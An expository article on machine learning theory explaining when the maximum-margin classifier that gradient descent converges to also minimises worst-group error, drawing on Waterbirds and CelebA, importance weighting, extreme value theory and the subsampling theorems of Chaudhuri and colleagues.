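# When the maximum-margin classifier is also the best classifier for the worst-off group

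## Groups, margins and where gradient descent ends up

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as a type of bird to a photograph. The usual way to train one is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the rule's parameters to minimise the average loss over all training examples. The loss is a number that measures how badly the rule does on one example. Because ERM minimises an average, a classifier can do well overall and still fail on a kind of example, or group, that is rare in the training data. Researchers in group robustness look for classifiers whose accuracy on their worst group is as high as possible.

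Many classifiers may fit the same training data perfectly, and a training algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to end up at one of them rather than another. Theorists have shown that, for linear classifiers, gradient descent converges to the one with the largest margin. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible link between this research and work on group robustness: under certain conditions, the maximum-margin classifier also has the best worst-group accuracy. It is not obvious what those conditions are or how often real data meet them.

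### Groups and spurious features

The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to predict whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

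A group is the set of examples that share a label and an attribute, here the background, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The bird is the core feature, since it predicts the label in every group. The background is a spurious feature. It correlates with the label only because some groups are much larger than others, and a classifier that relies on it will tend to misclassify waterbirds on land.

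CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has the same structure. The label is whether the person has blond hair and the attribute is gender. Hill and colleagues give the size of each group in the two training sets:

| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Non-blond woman | 71,629 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Non-blond man | 66,874 |
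| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Blond woman | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Blond man | 1,387 |

The worst-group error of a classifier is its highest error rate on any group in the population, as opposed to the training sample:

worst-group error = max over groups g of Pr(prediction ≠ y | group g)

Worst-group accuracy is one minus this, and it can be far below average accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, by ERM, it reached 97.3% average test accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The smallest groups barely affect the average. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, and at that frequency, misclassifying all of them would lower average accuracy by only 1.2 points.

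On the training images, the same networks were at least 99.9% accurate even on the worst group. They had fitted both the rare and the common examples, and failed only on new images, so it matters which of the many perfect fits training produces.

### The four-group model

Real images are too messy for proofs. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, use a model that keeps only the group structure. The label y and the attribute a each take the value +1 or −1, and an input is a vector

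x = y·μ + a·ψ + noise

where μ and ψ are fixed vectors at right angles to each other. The component of x along μ is the core feature and the component along ψ is the spurious one. The noise has the same distribution in all four groups and is spherically symmetric, meaning that it looks the same in every direction. In the two majority groups a = y, and each has p training points. In the two minority groups a = −y, and each has m points, with p much larger than m.

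A linear classifier with weight vector w and intercept b predicts the sign of w·x + b, and its decision boundary is the set where w·x + b = 0. If w has length one and b = 0, the mean of each majority group lies at a distance w·μ + w·ψ on the correct side of the boundary, and the mean of each minority group at w·μ − w·ψ. Any positive weight on the spurious feature therefore moves the majority groups away from the boundary and the minority groups towards it.

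Suppose μ has length 3 and ψ has length 2. The invariant classifier points along μ, using only the core feature, and puts all four means at distance 3 from its boundary. The classifier that points along μ + ψ, which Chaudhuri and colleagues call the spurious classifier, puts the majority means at about 3.6 and the minority means at about 1.4. It would be ideal if the minority groups did not exist. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that when all four groups are present, the invariant classifier has the lowest worst-group error of any linear classifier.

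Neither dataset fits this model exactly. The model has equal classes, but in Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. CelebA has one very small group instead of two, since non-blond men are nearly as numerous as non-blond women.

### The margin and the support vector machine

Training data are linearly separable if some linear classifier puts every training point on the correct side of its boundary. Usually infinitely many do, because one can tilt or shift the boundary a little without touching a point. The margin of such a classifier is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point:

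margin = min over training points i of y_i(w·x_i + b) / ‖w‖

The maximum-margin classifier, also called the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), is the one for which this distance is largest. There are two equivalent ways to find it.

One is to solve an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every training point i

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not move the boundary, so we can fix the scale by requiring y(w·x + b) to equal 1 at the nearest point. That point's distance from the boundary is then 1/‖w‖, so the w with the smallest norm gives the widest margin. The points where y(w·x + b) equals 1 are the support vectors.

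The other way is geometric. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them, like a rubber band stretched round pins on a board. The boundary crosses the middle of the shortest segment between the hull of the positive examples and the hull of the negative ones, at right angles to the segment. The margin is half the segment's length. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' algebraic version, w is the unit vector that maximises the gap between the lowest value of w·x among the positives and the highest among the negatives, and b is set so that the boundary lies halfway across the gap.

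A small dataset shows that the convex hulls and the optimisation problem give the same margin. Let the support vectors be (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) with label +1, and their mirror images (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5) with label −1. The convex hulls of the two classes are closest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are 2√2 apart, so the margin is half that distance, √2. The optimisation problem gives w = (½, ½) and b = 0. The length of w is 1/√2, so the margin, which is the reciprocal of that length, is again √2.

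Adding training points inside the hull of their own class does not move the maximum-margin boundary, however many are added. A group's size therefore affects the boundary only through any extreme points that the additional examples contribute.

### Where gradient descent ends up

Training can produce a large margin even when the loss doesn't explicitly include one. The most common loss for classification is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−s)), where s = y(w·x + b) is an example's score. The score is the example's distance from the boundary multiplied by ‖w‖, with a minus sign if the example is on the wrong side. Gradient descent lowers the average loss by taking small steps in the direction of steepest decrease. If the data are separable, then once every training point is on the correct side, scaling up w and b raises every score and lowers every loss. The loss therefore approaches zero without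 reaching it, and ‖w‖ grows without bound.

The length of w has no effect on predictions, though. Only its direction does, a distinction that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats as essential to the result. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction converges. Write ŵ for the solution of the SVM problem and w(t) for the weights after t steps. Then

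w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t)

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. Dividing by the length leaves w(t)/‖w(t)‖ → ŵ/‖ŵ‖. The starting point does not matter, nor does the step size as long as it is small enough, although the logarithm makes the approach very slow.

For a correctly classified point with a high score s, the logistic loss is almost exactly exp(−s), and so is the strength of the point's pull on w. If two points lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary, their pulls are in the ratio exp(−‖w‖) to exp(−2‖w‖), so the nearer point pulls exp(‖w‖) times as hard. That factor is 2.7 at ‖w‖ = 1 and about 22,000 at ‖w‖ = 10. As the weights grow, all but the nearest points lose their influence, and each further step is a combination of support vectors alone. Since w grows without bound, the contributions from earlier steps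 become negligible by comparison, and in the limit w is also a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Together with the constraint that all points score at least 1, this property characterises the SVM solution.

This argument depends on the exponential tail. If the loss decayed as a power of the score, the ratio between the two pulls would stay the same however long w became, and the distant points would continue to influence the classifier. Soudry and colleagues report later work showing that such losses do not lead to the maximum-margin classifier.

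*Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* derives the same limit by tracking a weight on each example. The weight is the example's share of the gradient's total pull on w, so the weights add up to one. Gradient descent on w also moves these weights towards the solution of a second optimisation problem, whose optimal value is the maximum margin. The algorithm in effect reweights the data during training, and in the limit all the weight is on support vectors.

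The theorem covers linear classifiers, so it applies to a deep network most directly at the last layer, which is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute. *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) extends it to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a few examples, but in an experiment by Soudry and colleagues the popular optimiser Adam fitted the data perfectly and settled on a different direction. The theorem's classifier has no intercept, and the usual way to include one, adding a constant feature to every input, produces a classifier that minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖². Both versions should put b near zero in the four-group model, where the two labels mirror each other, but they may differ when the classes are as unequal as those in Waterbirds.

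### Why fixed weights drop out

An obvious remedy for small groups is to multiply the loss on each example by a fixed weight, typically larger for rarer groups. In Waterbirds, giving every group the same total weight would make each waterbird on land count about 62 times as much as each landbird on land.

On separable data this changes nothing in the limit. For an example with weight q and score s, the weighted loss in the tail is

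q·exp(−s) = exp(−(s − ln q))

Giving a point weight q amounts to subtracting ln q from its score, or about 4.1 for q = 62. Scores grow without bound during training, so this constant matters less and less. An upweighted point acts like an unweighted point that lies ln q / ‖w‖ nearer to the boundary. For q = 62, that distance is 0.41 when ‖w‖ is 10 and 0.041 when it is 100, and it approaches zero as ‖w‖ grows.

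Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, made this precise. After t steps, the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most of the order of

(log n + D + M) / (γ·log t)

where n is the number of examples, γ is the maximum margin, M bounds how extreme the weights are, and D measures the mismatch between the chosen weights and those that the SVM solution itself places on the support vectors. The weights appear only in the numerator, which stays fixed while log t grows. Well-chosen weights can speed up the approach, but they cannot redirect it.

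Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already seen the effect in networks that the theorem does not cover. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights clearly shifted how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this correlation had disappeared. Networks with different class weights agreed on 82% of test labels on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% comes from majority votes over nine runs, which removes some noise and makes the figure slightly high for this comparison. An L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights, restored part of the class weights' influence. This fits the algebra, because ln q / ‖w‖ cannot vanish if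 ‖w‖ stops growing.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that, at least under the conditions it sets out, reweighting does not improve on empirical risk minimization (ERM) even when the weights change during training. The analysis covers group DRO, a method that keeps raising the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

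All of this depends on the data being linearly separable. When no linear classifier fits every training point, some errors are unavoidable and the weights help determine which ones. Xu and colleagues show that the weights then affect the final solution through the part of the data that cannot be separated. Even on separable data, the argument requires every weight to be positive. A weight of zero has no finite logarithm to cancel, and it removes the example from training. If that example was a corner of its class's convex hull, the hull shrinks and the maximum-margin boundary can move.

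## Two minimax problems and the geometry that can make them agree

The maximum-margin classifier (SVM) and the robust classifier both optimise a worst case, but the SVM maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, while the robust classifier minimises the highest error rate of any group.

Groups appear only in the robust problem, but one can add them to the SVM problem without changing its solution. Call the distance from the boundary to a group's nearest training point that group's margin. However we sort the training points into groups, the smallest distance over all points is also the smallest of the group margins:

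min over i of distance(i) = min over g of [min over i in g of distance(i)]

The SVM therefore maximises the margin of the worst group for every grouping, including groupings by attributes that nobody has recorded. Group DRO, by contrast, needs group labels. If a larger margin always meant a lower error rate, gradient descent on separable data would produce group robustness without them.

However, a group's margin depends only on the training point closest to the boundary, while its error rate is the share of the group's population on the wrong side, and most of that population is outside the training set. A single odd photograph can therefore move the SVM boundary without changing which boundary is best for the population.

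Sample size also affects the margin. Suppose two groups have the same noise and their means are equally far from the boundary, but the training set contains 10,000 points from one and 100 from the other. Their error rates are equal, but the larger sample will usually include a more extreme point and so have the smaller margin. The majority is then worse off by margin, and the SVM will move the boundary in its favour.

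### The best direction for the worst group

For spherically symmetric noise, the robust problem has a short solution. Let w have length one. The mean of the group with label y and attribute a lies at a distance

w·μ + ya(w·ψ) + yb

on the correct side of the boundary. The signs of y and a take all four combinations, so the smallest of the four distances is

w·μ − |w·ψ| − |b|

Let F(t) be the probability that the noise along a given direction is at most t. Spherical symmetry makes F the same for every direction, so a group whose mean lies at distance D from the decision boundary has error rate F(−D), whatever w is. Maximizing the smallest distance therefore minimizes the worst-group error.

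An intercept can only reduce that distance, so b = 0. The term |w·ψ| reaches its minimum of zero when w puts no weight on the spurious feature, and w·μ reaches its maximum of ‖μ‖ when w points along μ. Because μ and ψ are orthogonal, w = μ/‖μ‖ achieves both. The invariant classifier therefore attains the lowest possible worst-group error, F(−‖μ‖). Chaudhuri and colleagues reach the same result by checking the four sign combinations of w·ψ and b, and add that the solution is unique if F is strictly increasing.

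This is the best that a single linear classifier can do, but a pair of classifiers could do better. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) consider Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, a core offset of 1 and a spurious offset of 2. The invariant classifier then misclassifies 15.9% of every group. If one classifier handled only the majority groups and another only the minority groups, each could use the spurious feature as evidence, and the error would fall to 1.3%. Choosing between the two classifiers requires knowing whether a new example belongs to a majority or a minority group. A single classifier has to ignore the spurious feature because it helps one pair of groups exactly as much as it hurts the other.

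The formula w·μ − |w·ψ| − |b| is also the classifier's margin on a dataset that contains only the four group means. The invariant classifier is therefore a maximum-margin classifier for the means instead of the training points. The two minimax problems agree if replacing each mean with its group's training points does not change the boundary's direction.

### Groups as discs

Whether the direction changes depends on the outline of each cloud. A group's reach in a given direction is how far its training points extend from its mean in that direction. If the reach is the same in every direction, the SVM boundary is the same as if the group were a disc with that radius.

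For Gaussian noise this is a reasonable approximation. *On convex hull of Gaussian samples* (Davydov, 2010) shows that the convex hull of n Gaussian points, divided by √(2 ln n), converges to a fixed ellipsoid set by the noise covariance. For spherical noise in two dimensions, the ellipsoid is a disc. Convergence is slow. At n = 10,000, √(2 ln n) gives a radius of 4.29, but the expected maximum of that many standard normal values is 3.85. The expected maximum is therefore the better radius for samples of realistic size.

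The approximation fails if the noise has power-law tails. Davydov notes that the rescaled hull then remains random rather than converging to a fixed shape, because a few huge values determine it. The points must also come from one distribution. Davydov (2026), in *A counter-example linked to Gaussian convex hulls*, shows that the hull of independent Gaussian points can converge to any closed, bounded convex shape if their distributions can keep changing as the sample grows.

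Put the core feature on the horizontal axis and the spurious feature on the vertical one. In the positive class, the majority disc has its centre at (u, v) and radius R, and the minority disc has its centre at (u, −v) and radius r. The negative class is the mirror image through the origin, so b = 0. Write w = (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the tilt towards the spurious feature and θ = 0 is the invariant classifier. The two group margins are

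majority: u·cos θ + v·sin θ − R

minority: u·cos θ − v·sin θ − r

At θ = 0 they are u − R and u − r. If R is larger than r, the majority margin is the smaller one, and it alone limits the SVM. Tilting w towards the spurious feature raises the majority margin and lowers the minority margin. The smaller of the two is as large as possible when they are equal, which gives

sin θ = (R − r) / (2v)

The majority margin peaks at tan θ = v/u, where w points straight at the majority mean, in the direction μ + ψ. Beyond that angle both margins fall, so if they are still unequal there, the SVM tilts no further. This direction is the spurious classifier, and the SVM reaches it when R − r is at least 2v²/√(u² + v²).

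If R = r, the tilt is zero and the SVM is the invariant classifier, however large the spurious offset is. If the minority discs are larger, the tilt has the opposite sign and the majority groups become the worst off.

As a hypothetical example, let u = 6 and v = 3, and let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction. Each majority group has 10,000 training points and each minority group has 100. Let R = 3.85 and r = 2.51, the expected maxima of 10,000 and 100 standard normal values. Then sin θ = 1.34/6 ≈ 0.223, a tilt of about 13 degrees.

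| Direction of w | Tilt | Majority margin | Minority margin | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0° | 2.15 | 3.49 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Maximum margin | 12.9° | 2.67 | 2.67 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Cap (spurious) | 26.6° | 2.86 | 1.51 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹² | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The SVM has a larger margin than the invariant classifier (2.67 against 2.15), but its worst-group error is about 110 times as high. If the population has the same 100:1 proportions as the training set, the SVM's average error is also higher, at 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ against 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the SVM tilted as far as the cap, its worst-group error would be nearly 29,000 times that of the invariant classifier, but with these offsets that would require R − r to be at least 2.68.

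The formula also shows what does and does not reduce the damage. At the SVM solution the minority mean lies at a distance

u·cos θ − (R − r)/2

from the boundary. The spurious offset v has cancelled out of the second term. A stronger spurious feature produces a smaller tilt, but each degree of tilt then costs the minority groups more. Here they lose 0.67 in this way and another 0.15 because cos θ is slightly below one. A larger core offset lowers every group's error rate, but it does not straighten the boundary until the cap starts to bind, at about u = 13 in this example.

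The same ratio appears in Chaudhuri and colleagues' proofs, where it limits the weight that the SVM can place on the spurious feature. Their numerator is the difference between the reach of p points and the reach of m points, plus small terms for random fluctuation, and their denominator is 2‖ψ‖. To prove that the SVM converges to the spurious classifier, they assume that the difference in reach exceeds 2‖ψ‖, which would be 6 here. In the disc model a difference of 2.68 is enough, so their condition is much stronger than the result requires.

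The error rates in the table are far too low to measure on any test set, which is a limitation of the two-dimensional model. A straight line can separate tens of thousands of points in a plane only if errors are very rare in the population. Waterbirds networks, by contrast, misclassify up to 40% of their worst group. Their last layer uses 2,048 features, enough to separate a training set even when the populations overlap heavily. The disc model explains which way the boundary turns when groups differ in reach, but it cannot explain error rates as high as 40%.

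### Noise that differs by direction

Equal group sizes are not enough to make the two problems agree. Take two classes with means μ and −μ, the same number of training points in each, and no spurious feature at all. Let the noise be Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the noise spreads in each direction: its variance along w is wᵀΣw. Both classes then have the error rate

Φ(−w·μ / √(wᵀΣw))

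where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The error is lowest when the mean lies as many standard deviations from the boundary as possible, and the direction that achieves this is Σ⁻¹μ. If the noise in different features is uncorrelated, this means dividing each feature's mean by its variance, so that noisy features get less weight.

Gaussian noise is not essential here. *Minimax Probability Machine* (Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues) looks for the linear boundary that minimises the larger of two classes' error probabilities when only the means and covariances are known. If a class mean lies d standard deviations from the boundary, the error probability can be as high as 1/(1 + d²). At d = 6 that is 2.7%, compared with one in a billion for a Gaussian. Both error probabilities fall as d rises, so the best boundary is the same, and when the classes share a covariance matrix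 its direction is again Σ⁻¹μ. The later *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) interprets the problem geometrically using Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the spread of the data.

For the SVM, each class is now an ellipse instead of a disc. If ρ is the reach of the same number of standard normal points, the reach along w is ρ√(wᵀΣw), and the SVM chooses the unit vector w that maximises

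w·μ − ρ√(wᵀΣw)

The error depends on the ratio of w·μ to √(wᵀΣw), while the margin depends on a difference between them. When the noise is spherical, √(wᵀΣw) is the same for every unit vector, so both problems reduce to maximising w·μ. Otherwise, the two problems agree if μ lies along an axis of the ellipse, or if the two ellipses only just touch. When they just touch, the largest possible difference is zero, and the direction that achieves it also has the largest ratio. As the classes move apart, w·μ grows and the noise term does not, so the noise has less effect on the SVM's direction, which drifts towards μ.

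Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 in the first feature and 2 in the second, the means are at (6, 6) and (−6, −6), and each class has 10,000 training points. The best direction is 14 degrees from the first axis, and μ is at 45 degrees. If we treat the classes as ellipses with ρ = 3.85, the SVM's direction is at about 22 degrees and its error is 2.7 times the lowest possible. If the means move to (12, 12) and (−12, −12), the SVM's direction shifts to 32 degrees, while the best direction stays at 14.

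Changing the units would help, but discarding data would not, since the classes are already equal in size. Dividing the second feature by 2 makes the noise spherical, and the SVM on the rescaled data is the best classifier. Rescaling a feature cannot change the lowest achievable error, but it changes which boundary has the largest margin. *Maximum Relative Margin and Data-Dependent Regularization* (Shivaswamy and Jebara, 2010) identifies this sensitivity as a weakness of margin maximisation and warns that it can favour directions in which the data are widely spread. *Maxi–Min Margin Machine* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2008) traces the sensitivity to the SVM's reliance on a few support vectors. The paper shows that its own classifier, which also takes covariances into account, coincides with the SVM when both classes have the same spherical covariance.

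It is less clear how much this hurts performance on real data. Lanckriet and colleagues compared their linear classifier with a linear SVM on five benchmark datasets. Their classifier had the higher test accuracy on three and the SVM on two, with differences of 0.4 to 4.6 percentage points. They reported overall accuracy, not accuracy on each class, so the comparison gives little evidence about the worse-off class.

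A spurious feature can make the two classifiers agree again. Suppose the four-group model in two dimensions has equal group sizes and noise that is correlated between the core and spurious features. Tilting w in either direction might reduce the noise, but it also moves two of the four group means closer to the boundary. Let s² be the variance of the noise in the core feature and c its covariance with the noise in the spurious feature. The invariant classifier remains the robust optimum as long as |c|/s² ≤ v/u. When this holds and the groups are separable ellipses of equal reach, the SVM also points along μ. With u = 6, v = 3 and s² = 1, the two classifiers coincide for any covariance between −0.5 and 0.5.

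## The case that they coincide when all groups reach equally far

The two classifiers agree when all groups have the same reach, but groups usually differ in size. Larger groups reach further, and how much further depends on the tails of the noise, or how often it produces extreme values. Chaudhuri and colleagues used this idea to prove when the SVM converges to the invariant classifier and when it does not. Hill and colleagues cite this result for the coincidence of the two classifiers.

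Chaudhuri and colleagues wanted to explain why subsampling works well. Subsampling discards majority examples until the groups or classes are equal in size, and more sophisticated methods have no clear advantage over it in worst-group accuracy. Standard learning theory doesn't explain this. Its bounds apply to every classifier that fits the training data, including the worst one, and more classifiers fit a smaller dataset, so discarding data weakens the guarantee. To avoid this problem, they study a single classifier, the SVM, and how its boundary moves when the majority shrinks.

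### Unequal classes on a line

The analysis begins with two classes of unequal size, one feature and no groups. The majority class has label −1 and p training points centred at −μ. The minority class has label +1 and m points centred at μ. The noise is symmetric and has the same distribution in both classes.

A linear classifier on a line is just a threshold. By symmetry, the threshold with the lowest worst-class error (the higher of the two classes' error rates) is zero. The SVM puts its threshold halfway between the highest negative point and the lowest positive one. Let M_p be the largest noise value towards the other class among the p majority points, and M_m the largest among the m minority points. Then

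SVM threshold = ½[(−μ + M_p) + (μ − M_m)] = ½(M_p − M_m)

The class means cancel, so moving the classes apart does not reduce the shift. If the noise is standard normal, with p = 10,000 and m = 100, typical values of M_p and M_m are 3.72 and 2.33. The threshold is then about 0.70 too close to the minority class.

### Three types of tail

Extreme value theory describes how the largest of n independent draws, M_n, behaves as n grows. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is similar to the central limit theorem, but for maxima instead of averages. If M_n can be shifted and rescaled so that its distribution converges to a non-trivial limit, that limit belongs to one of three families. Let U(n) be the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n, which is a good guide to the typical size of M_n.

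- **Weibull type.** The noise has a finite maximum, as uniform noise does, and M_n closes in on it.
- **Gumbel type.** The main examples have unbounded tails that fall faster than any power law, such as Gaussian and exponential noise. Here M_n is approximately U(n) + a_n·Z, where Z is a random variable with a fixed distribution and a_n sets the size of the fluctuations.
- **Fréchet type.** The tail falls as a power law. M_n is approximately U(n)·Z, so its fluctuations grow as fast as its typical size.

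Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026), in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*, calculate the typical maximum of n draws for one or two examples of each type. It is 1 − 1/n for uniform noise between 0 and 1, about √(2 ln n) for standard Gaussian noise, ln n for exponential noise, and about n/π for Cauchy noise, which has a power-law tail. According to *Extremes and Records* (2019), the typical maximum scales as n^(1/α) for a power-law tail in which the probability of exceeding t falls as t^(−α).

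For Gaussian noise, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) quotes Fisher and Tippett's own warning that maxima approach their limiting distribution "with extreme slowness".

Chaudhuri and colleagues' abstract attributes the benefit of subsampling to "heavy tails", but their theorems concern Gumbel-type noise such as the Gaussian. Extreme value theorists call those tails light, and so do Chaudhuri and colleagues when they introduce the theory. Their analysis does not cover power-law tails, which theorists call heavy.

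### What subsampling does for unequal classes

For Gumbel-type noise, substituting the approximation for M_n into the SVM threshold gives

½[U(p) − U(m)] + ½(a_p·Z − a_m·Z′)

The first term is systematic and the second is random. Subsampling leaves m points in each class, which removes the systematic term.

Theorem 2 turns this into a guarantee. It sets μ just above U(p), so that the classes are barely separable, and compares the two terms through the ratio

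λ = max(a_m, a_p)·ln(3/δ) / [U(p) − U(m)]

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the threshold from the full data is at least ½(1 − λ)[U(p) − U(m)], while the threshold from the subsample is within ½λ[U(p) − U(m)] of zero. If λ is small, the subsampled classifier has a worst-class error of about 1/p. The full-data classifier's worst-class error is about the probability that a noise value exceeds ½[U(p) + U(m)]. This probability lies between 1/p and 1/m.

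For exponential tails, that probability is 1/√(pm). With p = 10,000 and m = 100, the minority class's error rate is about 0.1%, ten times what it would be with the threshold at zero. For Gaussian noise, it is 0.13%. The guarantee requires a much larger imbalance than this. With exponential tails and 90% confidence, the two bounds on the thresholds separate only when the majority is more than 3,600 times as large as the minority.

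Theorem 3 covers Gaussian noise when the minority is a fraction β of the majority, so that m = βp. It bounds the two worst-class errors by

subsampled ≤ 2ε/(γp)

full data ≥ ε·γ^(1/4) / (2p·β^(1/12))

where ε and γ control the probability that the guarantee fails. That probability is below one only if γ is less than 1/3, and in that case the second bound exceeds the first only if β is below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. No real dataset is so unbalanced. The theorem establishes the trend as β tends to zero, and its bounds greatly understate the effect.

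When μ is close to √(2 ln p), the smallest value that keeps the classes separable, shifting the threshold by a small distance t multiplies the minority class's error by about exp(μt). In the limit, the full-data classifier then typically has √(p/m) times the lowest possible worst-class error, which is ten times when p/m is 100. The subsampled classifier's worst-class error is typically √3 ≈ 1.7 times the lowest possible, because two samples of equal size rarely have equal maxima.

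For bounded noise, Theorem 4 of Chaudhuri and colleagues shows that the full-data threshold is at least as close to zero as the subsampled one with constant probability, which is at least about 1/16 for uniform noise. This rules out a theorem that subsampling does better with high probability, but it is weaker than their conclusion that subsampling makes no difference.

The stronger conclusion still holds for uniform noise. If the noise is uniform on an interval of length one, the largest of m values falls short of the edge by about E/m, where E is an exponential random variable with mean one. When p is much larger than m, the majority's shortfall is negligible, so the full-data threshold is off by about E/(2m). The subsampled threshold is off by about |E − E′|/(2m), where E′ is an independent copy of E. The two errors have approximately the same distribution because |E − E′| has the same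 distribution as E.

Theorem 5 extends the Gumbel-type result to many features, where training also has to find the direction of w. It requires the distance ‖μ‖ to exceed the majority's reach. It also requires an imbalance large enough that even the q-th largest majority noise value, where q grows with the number of features, exceeds four times the minority's reach. Gaussian reach grows as √(2 ln n) with group size n, so the majority size p has to be larger than roughly m¹⁶, where m is the minority size. A minority of 100 would need a majority of more than 10³². Chaudhuri and colleagues' example sets m = ln p.

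### Unequal groups

With four groups and balanced classes, unequal reach changes the direction of the SVM instead of its intercept. The theorems about groups assume spherically symmetric noise and a "concentration condition". Under this condition, with high probability, the reach of n points lies between X(n) − c(n) and X(n) + C(n) in every direction, where c(n) and C(n) shrink to zero as n grows. In two dimensions, a large group therefore looks like a disc of radius X(n).

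Theorem 7 gives the case in which the two classifiers coincide. If p and m both grow and

[X(p) − X(m)] / (2‖ψ‖) → 0

then, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, the SVM converges to the invariant classifier. The ratio is sin θ from the disc model, where θ is the SVM's tilt towards the spurious feature.

Apart from the small fluctuations, the proof follows the disc argument, with X(p) and X(m) as the radii. If w tilted away from the spurious feature, the majority margin would be the smaller one, and reducing the tilt would raise it. If w tilted towards the spurious feature by more than θ, the minority margin would be the smaller one, and reducing the tilt would raise that margin. The best tilt therefore lies between zero and θ, and θ tends to zero by assumption.

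The fluctuations could still move the optimum, but if they change the objective by at most c + C, they lower the weight on the core feature by at most (c + C)/(‖μ‖ + ‖ψ‖), which also tends to zero.

Theorem 6 covers the opposite extreme. Suppose that the gap in reach satisfies

X(p) − X(m) ≥ 2‖ψ‖ + c(p) + C(m)

The centres of the majority and minority discs in a class are 2‖ψ‖ apart, so this condition places the minority disc inside the majority disc. The minority's training points then cannot affect the boundary, so the SVM maximises the majority margin alone and converges to the spurious classifier, which points along μ + ψ.

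The comparison of errors follows from the distances of the group means. Under the spurious classifier, the mean of each minority group lies at

(‖μ‖² − ‖ψ‖²) / √(‖μ‖² + ‖ψ‖²)

from the boundary, on the wrong side if the expression is negative. This is always less than ‖μ‖. After subsampling, all groups have m points and the gap in reach is zero. Theorem 7 then applies, and every group mean lies at a distance approaching ‖μ‖. Subsampling therefore has the lower worst-group error, with probability at least 1 − 12δ.

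Chaudhuri and colleagues illustrate Theorem 6 with Gaussian noise and m = p^τ, with τ < 1. Ignoring terms in δ, they set ‖μ‖² = 3 ln p and ‖ψ‖² = (κ/4)·ln p. The condition holds for large p if κ is below 2(1 − √τ)². For τ = ½, where the minority size is the square root of the majority size, the spurious offset must be less than 12% of the core offset, so the "spurious classifier" points less than seven degrees away from the invariant one.

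The worst-group error can be much further above its optimum when Theorem 6 does not apply. At the limit of the theorem's condition with τ = ½, the error is roughly p^0.06 times the optimum, or 1.8 times for p = 10,000. If ‖ψ‖ is instead as large as ‖μ‖ and everything else stays the same, the SVM no longer converges to the spurious classifier, which would be 45 degrees away, and the disc model gives almost the same seven-degree tilt. But the worst-group error is now roughly p^0.36 times the optimum, or 27 times for p = 10,000, because each degree of tilt raises the minority groups' error more when the spurious feature is strong. So whether the SVM converges to the spurious classifier is a poor measure of the harm to minority groups.

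### More than two features

Theorems 8 and 9 extend the group results to d features, of which d − 2 contain only noise. The SVM can also put weight on these noise features. If reach is the same in every direction, doing so does not shorten any group's reach, but it leaves less weight for the core and spurious features. The proofs fix the length η of the component of w in the plane of μ and ψ, solve the two-dimensional problem for that η, and then show that the best η tends to one.

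Theorem 8 has the same condition as Theorem 6, with reach measured in d dimensions. Theorem 9 has the condition of Theorem 7 and also requires the gap in reach and the fluctuations to become small relative to ‖μ‖.

The assumption of equal reach in all directions becomes very demanding as d grows. For Gaussian noise, Chaudhuri and colleagues bound the upward fluctuation by a quantity of the order

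d·ln(…) / √(2 ln n)

where the logarithm in the numerator contains further terms in n, d and δ. For this to be small, n has to be larger than e^(d²). With four features that is already about 9 million points, and with the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50's last layer it is out of the question.

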